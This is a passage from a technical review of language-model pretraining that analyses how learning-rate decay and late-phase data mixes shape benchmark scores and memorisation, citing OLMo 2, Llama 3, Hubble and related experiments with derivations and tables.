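| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 67.5 → 69.5 | 81.3 → 83.8 | 84.8 → 86.4 | 84.2 → 89.7 |
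| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.8 → 66.5 | 75.8 → 77.2 | 79.4 → 81.5 | 82.4 → 83.0 |
| Average | 31.9 → 43.7 | 53.0 → 62.9 | 58.9 → 68.3 | 66.3 → 73.3 |

The gains are uneven across benchmarks. In the 7-billion-parameter model, GSM8K and DROP account for almost two thirds of the 9.9-point rise in the average score. (The text of the OLMo 2 paper gives the rise as 10.6 points, which does not match its table.) The other eight benchmarks rose by about 4.5 points on average. WinoGrande scores hardly changed at any model size, and HellaSwag scores rose by more than 2.5 points only in the largest model.

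The average gain also shrinks with model size, from 11.8 points in the smallest model to 7.0 in the largest, which had less room to improve. The contrast was sharper in Llama 3, where annealing on mathematics training sets helped the 8-billion-parameter model but did almost nothing for the 405-billion one. Before mid-training, the smallest OLMo 2 model scored close to 25% on MMLU and ARC Challenge, about what guessing would get, so part of its large gain on those tests may come from learning to handle multiple-choice questions at all.

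### Separating the causes

Between the two sets of scores, the learning rate fell to zero, the data mix changed, the models trained on more tokens, and the team averaged several runs for the three larger models. Averaging explains little of the gain. On the six candidate mixes that Walsh and colleagues tested, it added between 0.3 and 2.0 points to the best single run's average multiple-choice score, and the 1-billion-parameter model, which wasn't averaged, gained the most. The extra tokens probably matter little too, since 50 billion is just over 1% of what the 7-billion-parameter model had already trained on. The effects of the learning rate and the data are harder to separate.

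Benchmark scores can jump even when neither the learning rate nor the data mix changes. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Index-1.9B, a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. Between 1 trillion and 1.2 trillion tokens, with the learning rate and data mix unchanged, its score on the Chinese exam questions of C-Eval rose from about 27 to 36, and its MMLU score from about 26 to 33. The researchers have no explanation for the jump. If Bilibili had changed the mix at 1 trillion tokens, people would have attributed the gains to the new data.

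A proper test continues training from one pre-decay checkpoint in four ways, each for the same number of tokens. The learning rate either stays constant or decays, and the data mix either stays the same or changes.

| | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate held | $S_{00}$ | $S_{01}$ |
| Learning rate decayed | $S_{10}$ | $S_{11}$ |

Here $S$ is the score at the end of each run. The total gain then splits into three parts:

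$$S_{11}-S_{00} = (S_{10}-S_{00}) + (S_{01}-S_{00}) + I$$

$$I = S_{11}-S_{10}-S_{01}+S_{00}$$

The first bracket is the gain from decay alone, and the second is the gain from the new data alone. The interaction $I$ is the effect of combining the two changes beyond the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the score is 50 with neither change, 54 with only the decay, 53 with only the new data, and 60 with both. The new data adds 3 points at a constant learning rate but 6 points during a decay, so the interaction is 3 points. The share of the total gain due to the data is therefore 30% or 60%, depending on whether the data's effect is measured at a constant learning rate or during a decay.

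### What the decay and the data each did for OLMo 2

Walsh and colleagues ran part of this design while choosing their late data. They took the 7-billion-parameter model after 4 trillion tokens of training and decayed its learning rate over another 50 billion tokens on each of several mixes, including the original pretraining mix. The filtered mix in the table below combines strictly filtered web pages with code, papers and other reference text. The mix in the last column has mathematics and instructions in place of most of the code and reference text.

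| | Before decay | Decay, original mix | Decay, filtered mix | Decay, filtered web with mathematics and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice average | 69.6 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Average on tasks with written answers | 63.2 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.2 |
| MMLU | 59.8 | 61.8 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| 200 GSM8K questions | 28.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 | 46.5 |

If we take the checkpoint before decay as a stand-in for $S_{00}$, how much of the gain is due to the data depends heavily on the benchmark. Decay on the original mix produced 4.4 of the 6.1 points gained on the multiple-choice average, and 2.0 of the 3.3 on MMLU. (The paper's text gives the 2.0 as 20, evidently missing a decimal point.) On tasks with written answers, it produced only 1.3 of the 7.0 points. It produced none of the 18 points gained on GSM8K, where the score fell by 1.5 points, but that is three questions out of 200, too few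 to call a loss.

The learning-rate decay would probably have accounted for more of the improvement under a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The cosine schedule had already lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's learning rate to about a fifth of its peak by this point, so the "before" scores included much of the benefit of decay.

Better web pages did not raise the GSM8K mathematics score, even though the filtered mix contained about 5% mathematical web pages and proof code, compared with 0.6% in the original mix. Adding instruction data to filtered web pages and reference text, with no mathematics source, raised the score to 46.0. Adding mathematics without the instructions raised it to 52.0, and adding both raised it to 46.5. These three results are too close to rank, because the test used only 200 questions and the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points. The finished OLMo 2 mix,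 which included billions of tokens of synthetic word problems, produced a much higher score than any of them. Part of the gain may come from late-phase data built from benchmarks or made to resemble them.

These experiments don't include $S_{01}$, a run on the new mix without the decay. They can therefore show what the new data adds during a decay, but not whether it would have added as much at a constant learning rate. The MiniCPM comparison of two decays also lacks this run.

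OLMo 3 gives a sense of how much the data alone can change a model. Ettinger and colleagues annealed on 100 billion tokens of two deliberately lopsided mixes. One had extra web pages, questions and instructions but no mathematics, code or reasoning traces. The other had extra mathematics, code and reasoning traces but no instructions or question-and-answer data.

| Group of benchmarks | Questions and instructions | Mathematics, code and reasoning | Final mix |
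|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| Code | 11.9 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 66.3 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 78.1 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| Questions with written answers | 72.5 | 65.9 | 73.1 |

The choice of mix changed scores by 33 points in mathematics and 24 in code. Concentrating the mix on mathematics and code also lowered scores by 8.5 points on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology. Adding more web pages, questions and instructions than the final mix contained barely improved scores on the tasks they were meant to help. For these tasks, the model seems to need some suitable late data but gains little from more of it.

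In a separate experiment, Ettinger and colleagues compared two 100-billion-token runs, one on an intermediate mix and the other on the same mix without its instructions and reasoning traces. The full mix did better on all six groups of benchmarks, averaging 50.7 compared with 48.8. Mathematics gained the most, at 5.6 points.

Li and colleagues at Bilibili isolated the effect of instruction data more cleanly. They started two runs from the same constant-phase checkpoint and decayed the learning rate over 50,000 steps in each. Both runs used natural text with a larger share of books, papers and encyclopedias, and in one of them 7% of the data was instructions. Both improved sharply once the decay began, but the run with instructions scored about 7 points higher on MMLU (51.2 vs. 43.8), 17 higher on ARC Challenge (59.6 vs. 42.8) and 16 higher on GSM8K (28.9 vs. 12.8).

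The same instructions lowered HellaSwag from 63.2 to 57.8. Bilibili released two models that also differ in whether the decay included instruction data, but the one with instructions scored higher on HellaSwag, at 80.7 compared with 62.6. Li and colleagues do not discuss the reversal. It suggests some caution about drawing conclusions from a single benchmark and a single pair of runs, even when the experiment is well designed.

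### Do the two changes reinforce each other?

Another Bilibili experiment comes closest, among published work, to the full two-by-two design. Li and colleagues trained models with either a cosine or a warmup-stable-decay schedule, each with and without a higher proportion of curated data over the last 10% of training. In the warmup-stable-decay runs, that last 10% was also the decay phase.

Combining the warmup-stable-decay schedule with curated data gave the best average score, 38.10, higher than either change alone. With the cosine schedule, adding the curated data lowered the score slightly. Li and colleagues conjecture that a model needs time to adapt when its data changes, and that the learning rate near the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this. They plan further experiments to check this explanation.

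A comparison of learning rates makes the conjecture plausible. On a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak, the learning rate has fallen to 12% of the peak when 10% of the steps remain, and it averages about 11% over those steps. A linear decay over the same steps, from the peak to the same end point, averages 55%. With the linear decay, the model can therefore move about five times as far in response to the new data, if the gradients are of similar size and direction.

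But the experiment is weak evidence. The Index report doesn't give the model's size or the number of seeds, and it states only one of the four scores, 38.10, in its text. That score is an average over six benchmarks, most of them four-option multiple choice, where guessing gets about 25. The released 1.9-billion-parameter model without instruction data scored 50.6 on the same six, so the test model was probably much smaller or trained for much less time. A "slight" drop in one run of such a model could easily be noise.

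The experiment also differs slightly from the two-by-two design, because the learning rate decays in all four runs, though not always at the same time. This would be a serious problem if the schedules alone changed the results, but in a separate comparison with a 0.1-billion-parameter model and 1 trillion tokens, Li and colleagues found that cosine, linear and warmup-stable-decay schedules finished with essentially the same validation loss and similar benchmark scores. That makes it more likely that an interaction, if it is real, comes from the learning rate in use when the new data arrives.

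OLMo 2 is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the conjecture. Its models also received their new data late in a cosine schedule, when the learning rate was 10–20% of its peak, yet mathematics scores doubled or nearly tripled in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. A low learning rate evidently doesn't stop a model from learning from late data. The kind of data may explain some of the difference. Bilibili's curated text was largely books, encyclopedias, papers and technical material, and in OLMo 2, too, filtered pages and reference text added little beyond the effect of the learning-rate decay. Experiments that move the same data to different points in a run are a better way to settle this.

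### How much the decay buys on its own

The gain from decay alone, $S_{10}-S_{00}$, is the easiest part to measure because measuring it requires no new data. Two groups have measured it as a change in loss, and they disagree about whether it is roughly the same for every model.

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) is a study for a European consortium that is developing open models. The team trained networks of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, using the same filtered web data from start to finish. They tried five peak learning rates, from 0.00025 to 0.004, and a range of batch sizes. They compared the loss at a constant learning rate with the loss after the learning rate had decayed over the last 20% of the same token budget, and repeated this for a series of budgets from 6 billion tokens upwards.

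The gain from decay was larger with a higher learning rate and a smaller batch. This fits the noise formula $\Delta L \propto \eta/B$, in which high rates and small batches leave more noise for the decay to remove. The gain also tended to grow as training went on, and larger models gained more than smaller ones at the same settings.

von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, had come to a different conclusion. They studied models that learn to restore text after random masking or replacement of its tokens, instead of predicting one token after another. Decaying the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training lowered the loss by 2.45%, with a 99% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.138 percentage points, whatever the batch size or length of training. The best learning rate and batch size stayed about the same with or without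 the decay. If this holds generally, researchers can skip the decay in their trial runs and apply a fixed correction at the end.

The direct comparisons behind the 2.45% used models with 25 and 85 million parameters. Von Rütte and colleagues had no runs without decay for their models with 3 and 10 billion parameters, so they estimated the final loss without decay by extrapolating the earlier part of the loss curve. The large models' agreement with the 2.45% therefore depends on how accurate that extrapolation is.

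Some of the disagreement may come from how each group set its learning rates. Von Rütte and colleagues used a parameterisation designed to keep the best learning rate constant across model sizes, and they tried only two or three rates near the optimum for each batch size. Ajroldi and colleagues compared model sizes at the same nominal rate, but by their own fitted law, the best rate falls with size, roughly as $N^{-0.417}$ for $N$ parameters. The best rate for their largest model would then be less than a quarter of that for their smallest. A fixed rate is therefore relatively high for a large model, which would leave it with more noise to remove. Neither group tested this explanation.

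The OpenEuroLLM results are the better guide for ordinary language models because they come from next-token models and every comparison is between actual runs. The experiments use one seed by default and models much smaller than the ones developers release. Even so, the results suggest that a universal correction of 2.45% is unsafe.

Comparing checkpoints before decay can also lead to the wrong choice of learning rate. When Ajroldi and colleagues held the learning rate constant, the lowest rate they tried always gave the lowest loss, but after decay the best rate was up to four times higher.

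Walsh and colleagues had the same problem when they tested peak learning rates for OLMo 2. In their 7-billion-parameter model, higher rates gave a lower training loss early on, but lower rates eventually overtook them. Between the two lowest rates, $3\times10^{-4}$ and $6\times10^{-4}$, the crossover came well after 200 billion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have made the worse rate look better. A rate of $30\times10^{-4}$ was unstable even during warmup, and they abandoned it.

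The decay to zero then nearly eliminated the differences in loss between the four stable settings, and their benchmark scores were close too. The average over nine multiple-choice tasks was 62.5 for the lowest peak rate and between 63.6 and 64.1 for the other three. Doubling the length of the decay to 100 billion tokens raised each of those three averages by less than a point.

A developer could therefore make mid-training look more effective by using a higher learning rate before it. Scores would rise more during mid-training, but the finished model would be about as good as with the lower rate.

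## Why can late data count for more than its share of tokens?

Mid-training nearly tripled the GSM8K score of OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model with very little extra data, largely because of what that data contained. The data's position at the end of the run may also have helped. Each training step partly overwrites the effect of earlier steps, and no later pretraining overwrites the last phase. But the learning rate falls during that phase, which makes each step smaller and so reduces its effect. We can calculate how these two effects balance for a single parameter.

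### One parameter, many batches

Take one parameter $x$ again, but write $h$ for the curvature of the loss, since $\lambda$ is the usual symbol for weight decay, which comes in later. Suppose the batch at step $t$ has its own best value $b_t$, so that its gradient is $h(x-b_t)$. The update is then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t h)\,x_t + \eta_t h\,b_t.$$

The step moves $x$ a fraction $\eta_t h$ of the way towards $b_t$. Each later step $j$ keeps only a fraction $1-\eta_j h$ of what was there before. The weight of batch $t$ in the final parameter is therefore

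$$w_t = \eta_t h\prod_{j>t}(1-\eta_j h) \;\approx\; h\,\eta(t)\,\exp\!\left(-h\int_t^T \eta(s)\,ds\right),$$

where $T$ is the end of training and the approximation holds when $\eta h$ is small. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, derive the same weights for plain gradient descent. Together with the weight of the starting value, they sum to one.

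With a constant learning rate, only the exponential varies, so the last batch has the most weight. The weight falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) for every $1/(\eta h)$ steps back from the end. We can call this number of steps the memory of that direction.

Adding up the weights over a whole late phase gives a simple result. Let $S$ be the sum of the learning rates over all steps of the phase. The phase as a whole then has weight

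$$W = 1-e^{-hS}.$$

If a long main phase has settled $x$ at $a$, and the late mix pulls it towards $b$, then $x$ ends training at $(1-W)a + Wb$. The number of tokens affects this result only through $S$.

Suppose a run has a million steps, and the memory of some direction at the full learning rate is 10,000 steps. At a constant rate, the last 10,000 steps have a weight of 63%, although they contain 1% of the tokens. If the rate falls linearly to zero over those steps, $S$ halves and the weight drops to 39%. The minimum of the token-averaged loss would lie 1% of the way from $a$ to $b$.

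In a direction a hundred times flatter, the same decay phase has a weight of 0.5%, half its share of tokens. Late data can therefore outweigh the rest of the run in directions where the loss curves steeply, but it has little effect where the loss is flat. Wen and colleagues picture the loss as a river valley, in which the late mix largely determines where the parameters settle between the hillsides and the whole run determines how far downstream they are.

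The weight $W$ also matters only where the two mixes differ. If $a$ and $b$ are the same, the order of the data has no effect apart from noise.

### Where the weight peaks during a decay

Now let the learning rate fall linearly from $\eta_0$ to zero over $D$ steps, and let $u$ be the fraction of the decay that remains. The rate is $\eta_0 u$, and the learning rates still to come sum to $\eta_0 D u^2/2$. With $K = h\eta_0 D$, the weight of a batch is proportional to

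$$u\,e^{-Ku^2/2}.$$

The factor $u$ comes from the step size, and the exponential comes from overwriting by later steps. The derivative is proportional to $1-Ku^2$, so the weight peaks at $u = 1/\sqrt K$ if $K$ is greater than 1. If $K$ is 1 or less, the weight is highest at the start of the decay and falls from there.

$K$ is the length of the decay, measured in memories at the starting rate. The table compares $K = 25$ with $K = 4$, and each column is scaled so that its peak is 100%.

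| Fraction of the decay remaining | Weight, $K=25$ | Weight, $K=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (start) | 0.003% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 16% |
| 0 (end) | 0% | 0% |

For $K=25$, the weight peaks with a fifth of the decay left. Data from the last 40% of the decay gets 86% of the total weight, and data from before the decay gets almost none. For $K=4$, the weight peaks halfway through the decay, and data from before the decay keeps 14% of the total.

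In both cases, the last few batches count for little because the learning rate is almost zero. The last 5% of the decay has 3% of the weight for $K=25$ and 0.5% for $K=4$. If a developer saves its best text for those steps, the model will learn little from it. Experiments that place good data at different points in the run test how much this hurts the model in practice.

A real network's loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, so it has no single $K$ or peak. The sharpest directions depend on data from the last part of the decay, and the flattest depend on data from most of the run.

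### Assumptions that real networks break

The derivation treats $h$ as constant, but in a network the curvature changes during training and from one batch to the next. The $h$ in front of the exponential comes from the batch at step $t$, while the $h$ in the exponent comes from all the later batches. If the loss on those later batches hardly depends on a direction in parameter space, they do little to overwrite what was learned along it, so an unusual skill can survive a long stretch of unrelated text. Replay can protect an older skill by pulling the parameters back towards it.

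The derivation also assumes that the best value for a batch stays fixed. In a network, it depends on all the other parameters, which keep changing. Bergsma and Hestness's team calls this minimiser drift. An update that lowered the loss on its batch early in training may have no effect on that loss in the finished model, or may even raise it. Drift therefore makes early data less useful than the exponential alone would.

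Adam rescales each gradient, so the length of a step depends mostly on the learning rate and much less on how steep the loss is. The curvature $h$ then becomes an effective rate of forgetting that one has to estimate from experiments.

Finally, $w_t$ describes a parameter's position, while developers care about what the model can do. A small movement might be enough to make a model answer in the expected form, and a large one might leave its scores unchanged. The formula is useful for comparing schedules and spotting phases that are too short or too slow to matter, but it can't predict a benchmark score.

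### The averaging built into AdamW

Most developers train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If $g_t$ is Adam's rescaled gradient and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay, the update is

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\,g_t.$$

Writing $v_t = -g_t/\lambda$ turns this into $\theta_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\theta_{t-1} + \eta_t\lambda\,v_t$, which has the same form as the one-parameter update with $\lambda$ in place of $h$. The final parameters are therefore a weighted average of all the updates $v_i$, with coefficients

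$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda\prod_{j>i}(1-\eta_j\lambda).$$

Wang and Aitchison (2024) pointed out this averaging for a constant learning rate, and *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) extended it to learning rates that change.

The quantity $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is the timescale of the average, roughly the number of steps over which AdamW combines updates. With the common setting $\lambda=0.1$ and a learning rate of $4\times10^{-4}$, it is 25,000 steps, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth lengthens it to 250,000. The coefficients always sum to one (counting the starting parameters), so smaller coefficients for the last updates leave more weight for earlier ones. Learning-rate decay on its own therefore spreads the weight over the run instead of concentrating it on the late data.

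This spreading is useful because it averages away gradient noise, but a schedule can do too much of it. If a cosine and a linear schedule both fall from the same peak to zero, the summed learning rate over the last tenth of training is only about a sixth as large for the cosine, so its final updates have little effect. *Straight to Zero* reports a slight but consistent advantage for the linear schedule at 20 tokens per parameter, which fits this explanation.

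Bergsma and colleagues measured finished models' loss on each training batch, in the order the models had seen them, to see how well the models retained data from different points in a run. They call this a training re-evaluation curve. If position made no difference, the curve would be flat. Across about 600 curves, from models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, the loss was usually lowest on batches from somewhere in the later part of training.

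The shape of the curve depended mostly on the relative timescale, which is the AdamW timescale divided by the length of the run. In models with 610 million parameters, changing the learning rate, weight decay or batch size had the same effect if it changed the relative timescale by the same amount. A longer timescale moved the low point earlier. Models with 111 million and 3.3 billion parameters had matching curves at the same relative timescale, despite a thousandfold difference in training compute. Large changes to the settings that control how Adam averages recent gradients made little difference.

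The coefficients were not enough on their own, though. In a run whose learning rate repeatedly rose and fell to zero, the loss dipped for batches from late periods with a high rate but hardly at all for batches from early ones. Bergsma and colleagues therefore added a second factor to their prediction of the curve's shape:

$$\hat L(\hat t) = 1 - c(\hat t)^{1/2}\,\hat t^{\,m}$$

Here $\hat t$ is the fraction of training completed when the model saw the batch, and $m$ is an exponent fitted to small models. The factor $\hat t^{\,m}$ discounts early data and is a proxy for minimiser drift. With it, predicted and measured curves had a correlation of about 0.98 in larger models. The form fits the data well, but the quadratic model motivates it without proving it.

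Two 3.9-billion-parameter models give more direct evidence of drift. Both trained on the same data with the same settings, so their coefficients were identical, but one started from random parameters and the other from a model already trained on 900 billion tokens. The pretrained model retained data roughly as the coefficients predict, while the one that started from random parameters retained mainly the data from near the end. A late phase also starts from a well-trained model, so drift within it is probably small, while data from early in the run has been subject to drift for much longer.

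### What happened to text inserted early and late

If late data counts for more, a model should remember a text better when it sees it near the end of training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hubble* with a family of open models built for research on memorisation. They inserted book and Wikipedia passages, invented biographies, chats and benchmark questions into ordinary web text. Each item appeared a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256, so differences in memorisation could not come from some texts being easier to memorise. The insertions totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of a 100-billion-token corpus.

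The timing experiment used six models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Two models received the insertions only in the first or second half of training, and the other four received them only in a single quarter. The comparison model received them throughout.

The model that saw the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training. The one that saw them in the last quarter had memorised more than the comparison model. Wei and colleagues also tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps, using the Wikipedia passages and paraphrased sentences that appeared 256 times. In all four quarter runs, memorisation rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended, and then declined.

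The last quarter did best even though its learning rate was far lower, averaging about $6\times10^{-5}$ compared with about $3.5\times10^{-4}$ in the first quarter. The rate followed a cosine from $4\times10^{-4}$ to $4\times10^{-5}$ over 48,000 steps, after a warmup of 5%. These settings let us calculate how much weight each quarter should have. In the one-parameter model, weight decay and curvature both cause forgetting, and their rates add. The table compares forgetting from the published AdamW weight decay of 0.1 alone with a total forgetting rate ten times as high, which we chose for illustration.

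| Insertion window | Share of summed learning rate | Weight, forgetting rate 0.1 | Weight, forgetting rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 40% | 18% | 0.2% |
| Second quarter | 35% | 23% | 7% |
| Third quarter | 19% | 17% | 42% |
| Last quarter | 7% | 7% | 51% |
| Starting parameters | | 35% | 0% |

Weight decay alone predicts the wrong result. It gives the last quarter the least weight of the four, and the first quarter more than twice as much. A total forgetting rate of about 0.4 is enough to lift the last quarter above the average of the four, which is needed to match the comparison with evenly spread insertions. At a rate of 1, the first quarter also has almost no weight, which matches the lack of memorisation in the first-quarter model.

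So most of the forgetting in Hubble must come from later gradients and drift, and only a small part from the shrinking of weights. At the peak learning rate, the AdamW timescale was 25,000 steps, about half the run, but the models forgot the inserted text much faster. The timescale is therefore better understood as an upper limit on how long an update can last at a given learning rate.

Wei and colleagues also found that models memorised the same insertions less well when the corpus had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion. This is consistent with the weights summing to one, because with five times as many steps, each exposure gets about a fifth of the weight on average.

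A single exposure left very little trace. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from obscure books into the training data of their 1-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 500 billion tokens, and then used the model's loss to try to tell those passages apart from similar unseen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.52 for passages inserted once, 0.73 for those inserted 64 times and 0.999 for those inserted 256 times. Forgetting in the timing runs is therefore easiest to see for text repeated far more often than most documents are.

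### How fast a batch fades

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) studied forgetting one batch at a time. They retrained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens, with the learning rate falling linearly to zero over the last 10,000 steps. To save compute, they ran ten experiments in this one run. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the training tokens. They tested for interference between the experiments and found no sign of it.

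The forgetting experiment tracked three batches. The probability the model assigned to a batch jumped as soon as it had trained on that batch, and then much of the gain disappeared as training continued. The one-parameter model predicts this pattern, a step towards $b_t$ followed by gradual overwriting. Pagliardini and colleagues had already found the same pattern in a separate study of models trained with AdamW.

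Another of the ten experiments tested how long a trace lasts when the model sees the marked data only once. Bordt and Pawelczyk added small random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens of some training sequences, then later checked whether the model's gradients on those sequences still lined up with the noise. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test detected the noise more often than chance throughout training, and more often for sequences seen later, so some trace of early data evidently survives. The trend over the whole run doesn't show whether detection drops in the last steps of the decay, where the formula predicts a drop.

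If an example is repeated enough times, its effect can persist despite forgetting. When Bordt and Pawelczyk spread benchmark questions and their answers through the training data, four copies of a question raised accuracy at the end of training by only about 1 percentage point, while 144 copies raised it by 19.

The evidence from both projects supports the general account, but it mostly concerns particular strings of text. Memorisation experiments probably overstate how quickly a model would lose a general skill it learned early, because the rest of the training data reinforces a skill like arithmetic, which many documents require, but not an invented biography. The advantage of late data should be largest for material the rest of the corpus doesn't reinforce, such as an unusual format for questions and answers.

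### Llama 3: a stronger model or a phase too short to matter?

Meta tested whether annealing on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems, would make Llama 3 better at mathematics. On the validation sets, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly changed. Meta concluded that the larger model already reasons well and learns enough from examples in the prompt, so it doesn't need to train on similar questions.

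Bergsma and colleagues offer a different explanation. They point out that the 405B model's final annealing phase, at its printed length of 40 million tokens, lasted only about three optimizer steps, with a learning rate of at most $8\times10^{-7}$. They argue that the model would retain almost nothing from such a phase, whatever data it contained.

The arithmetic supports them if the experiment really used those settings. The learning rates of all pretraining steps sum to about 49. The table shows the phase's share of that sum and repeats the calculation for 40 billion tokens, in case the printed figure is a misprint. The last two rows give the weight $W$ for a fairly steep direction and a very steep one.

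| | 40 million tokens | 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 15.6 trillion training tokens | 0.00026% | 0.26% |
| Optimizer steps | 2.5 | 2,500 |
| Summed learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| Share of the run's summed learning rate | 0.000002% | 0.002% |
| $W$, if memory at the peak rate is 1,250 steps | 0.001% | 1% |
| $W$, if memory at the peak rate is 12.5 steps | 0.1% | 63% |

Even in the shorter phase, data would count for about four times its share of tokens in the fairly steep direction, though data with a tiny share would still count for very little.

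Adam's step size leads to the same conclusion without assuming anything about curvature. Adam typically moves each parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, so three steps at these rates would move a parameter by around a millionth. Adam also averages recent gradients, and in the common setting the newest gradient makes up a tenth of the average. If Meta used that setting and carried the running average over, only 27% of the average would come from the new data after three steps.

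Bergsma and colleagues' explanation becomes much weaker if the phase has 40 billion tokens. It would then last 2,500 steps, which could largely reset the steepest directions but would still barely affect flatter ones. A developer would have to take Meta's explanation more seriously.

Another problem is that Meta must have run the GSM8K and MATH test separately, because it kept benchmark training sets out of the final annealing phase. Meta does not give that run's length or learning rate for either model. Bergsma and colleagues assume that the run copied the final phase. Perhaps it did, but three training steps would be an odd basis for a conclusion about the reasoning ability of a 405-billion-parameter model.

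Some evidence from other models supports Meta's explanation. Mid-training also helped the larger OLMo 2 models less than the smaller ones, even though the larger models had a longer late phase and a substantial learning rate. But the largest model's GSM8K score still rose by 23 points, so these results don't show that the gain would vanish in a still larger model. Both explanations could be partly right.

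Deciding between them would require the number of tokens and steps in each of Meta's two experiments, the starting learning rate, and the share of benchmark questions in the mix. The scores before and after annealing would show how much room the 405B model had to improve. A control run with the same decay on ordinary data would show how much of the smaller model's gain came from the questions.

The most useful missing measurement is the 405B model's loss on the training questions before and after annealing. If that loss hardly changed, the model never learned from the questions, and the experiment can't show whether it needed them. If the loss fell clearly while the validation scores stayed the same, the phase was long enough to have an effect, and Meta's explanation becomes the better one. Annealing the 8B model for three steps at a hundredth of its peak learning rate would take little compute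 and provide a further check. If its 24.0% gain disappeared too, model size would no longer be needed to explain the difference between the two models.

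## Is the very end of training the best place for the best data?

Developers usually save their most carefully chosen data for the last stretch of pretraining, when the learning rate is falling or already low. The one-parameter calculation gives some reason to doubt this practice, since data from the last few steps of a decay has almost no weight in the final model. Several groups have tested the practice by moving the same data to different points in a run. In their experiments, late data did well if the learning rate was still high, but if the rate had already fallen, the same data often did better when used earlier.

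### The same code in ten different places

Bergsma and colleagues predict where in training good data will help most by measuring the finished model's loss on each batch it trained on, which they call the training re-evaluation curve. They compute the curve on a constant data mix, so that only the position varies. They hypothesise that position has much the same effect whatever the text is, and that a developer should therefore put the best data where the curve is lowest.

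To test this, they trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each, 45 billion from a general mix with no GitHub code and 5 billion from a mix with 30% GitHub code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code-heavy tokens in a different tenth of the run, and measured the loss on held-out text from the code-heavy mix. With all three schedules, the best tenth for the code-heavy tokens was the one where the curve was lowest.

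In the most striking case, the schedule keeps the learning rate at its peak for 70% of the run and then cuts it to a hundredth of that. The code-heavy tokens helped most when they came before the cut, and the re-evaluation curve rises after it. The last 30% of the steps account for only about 0.5% of the run's summed learning rate, so the model could learn little from them. The loss on new batches still falls steadily after the cut, but this mostly reflects noise averaging out. That would happen on any data, so the falling loss is not a reason to put the best data there.

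When the learning rate decays linearly to zero, the curve reaches its low point near the end of training, then rises as the rate approaches zero. Dividing the run into tenths is too coarse to test such a small shift. The shift could still matter in practice, because many late phases are shorter than a tenth of the run.

Bergsma and colleagues also tested placement in their pretrained 3.9-billion-parameter model. They raised the learning rate again and trained it on 18 billion more tokens, including a 1.3-billion-token segment with extra mathematics. At all three peak learning rates they tried, the model had a lower loss on held-out mathematical web pages when the segment came halfway through than when it came at the end. The differences were small, as expected, because the segment was only 0.14% of all the training tokens. At the highest rate, even the better placement left the model worse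 than before the extra training. Inserting the segment about 97% of the way through the original pretraining did as well as the best of these runs and needed no extra phase.

They also compared their predicted curves with published recipes. Feng and colleagues (2024) had tried several starting points for a high-quality mix and got the best results when it filled the last 40% of training, where the predicted curve for their settings is low. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the predicted dip is much narrower and fits the final 5.7% of training, when the team used its late mix. The first match is stronger evidence because Feng and colleagues had tested alternatives. The OLMo 2 team's choice looks reasonable given the prediction, but a different starting point might have worked just as well.

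A developer can use the curve to rank positions within one run, but not to choose between optimizer settings, because two settings with equally low curves can end with different validation losses.

### Sorting a whole run by quality

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, sorted the whole dataset rather than moving one block of it. They scored each document in a 30-billion-token set of filtered web text for quality, then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the documents in random order, from worst to best, or from best to worst.

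At a constant learning rate, sorting the data from worst to best gave a clearly lower validation loss than random order. Most of this advantage disappeared with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, and random order did better with a cosine schedule. The advantage also shrank as Luo and colleagues lengthened the decay from 6% to 37% of the run, or lowered the final learning rate. Under the cosine schedule, they made up part of the shortfall by splitting the data into three blocks and sorting within each, which moves some of the best text earlier, when the learning rate is higher.

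They attribute this to the lower learning rate, which shrinks the useful part of each update along with the noise. The same effect may explain why curated data at the end of a cosine schedule didn't help Bilibili's Index model.

Decaying the learning rate removes noise but may waste the best data. Luo and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and tried to remove the noise by averaging the last six checkpoints instead. The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks.

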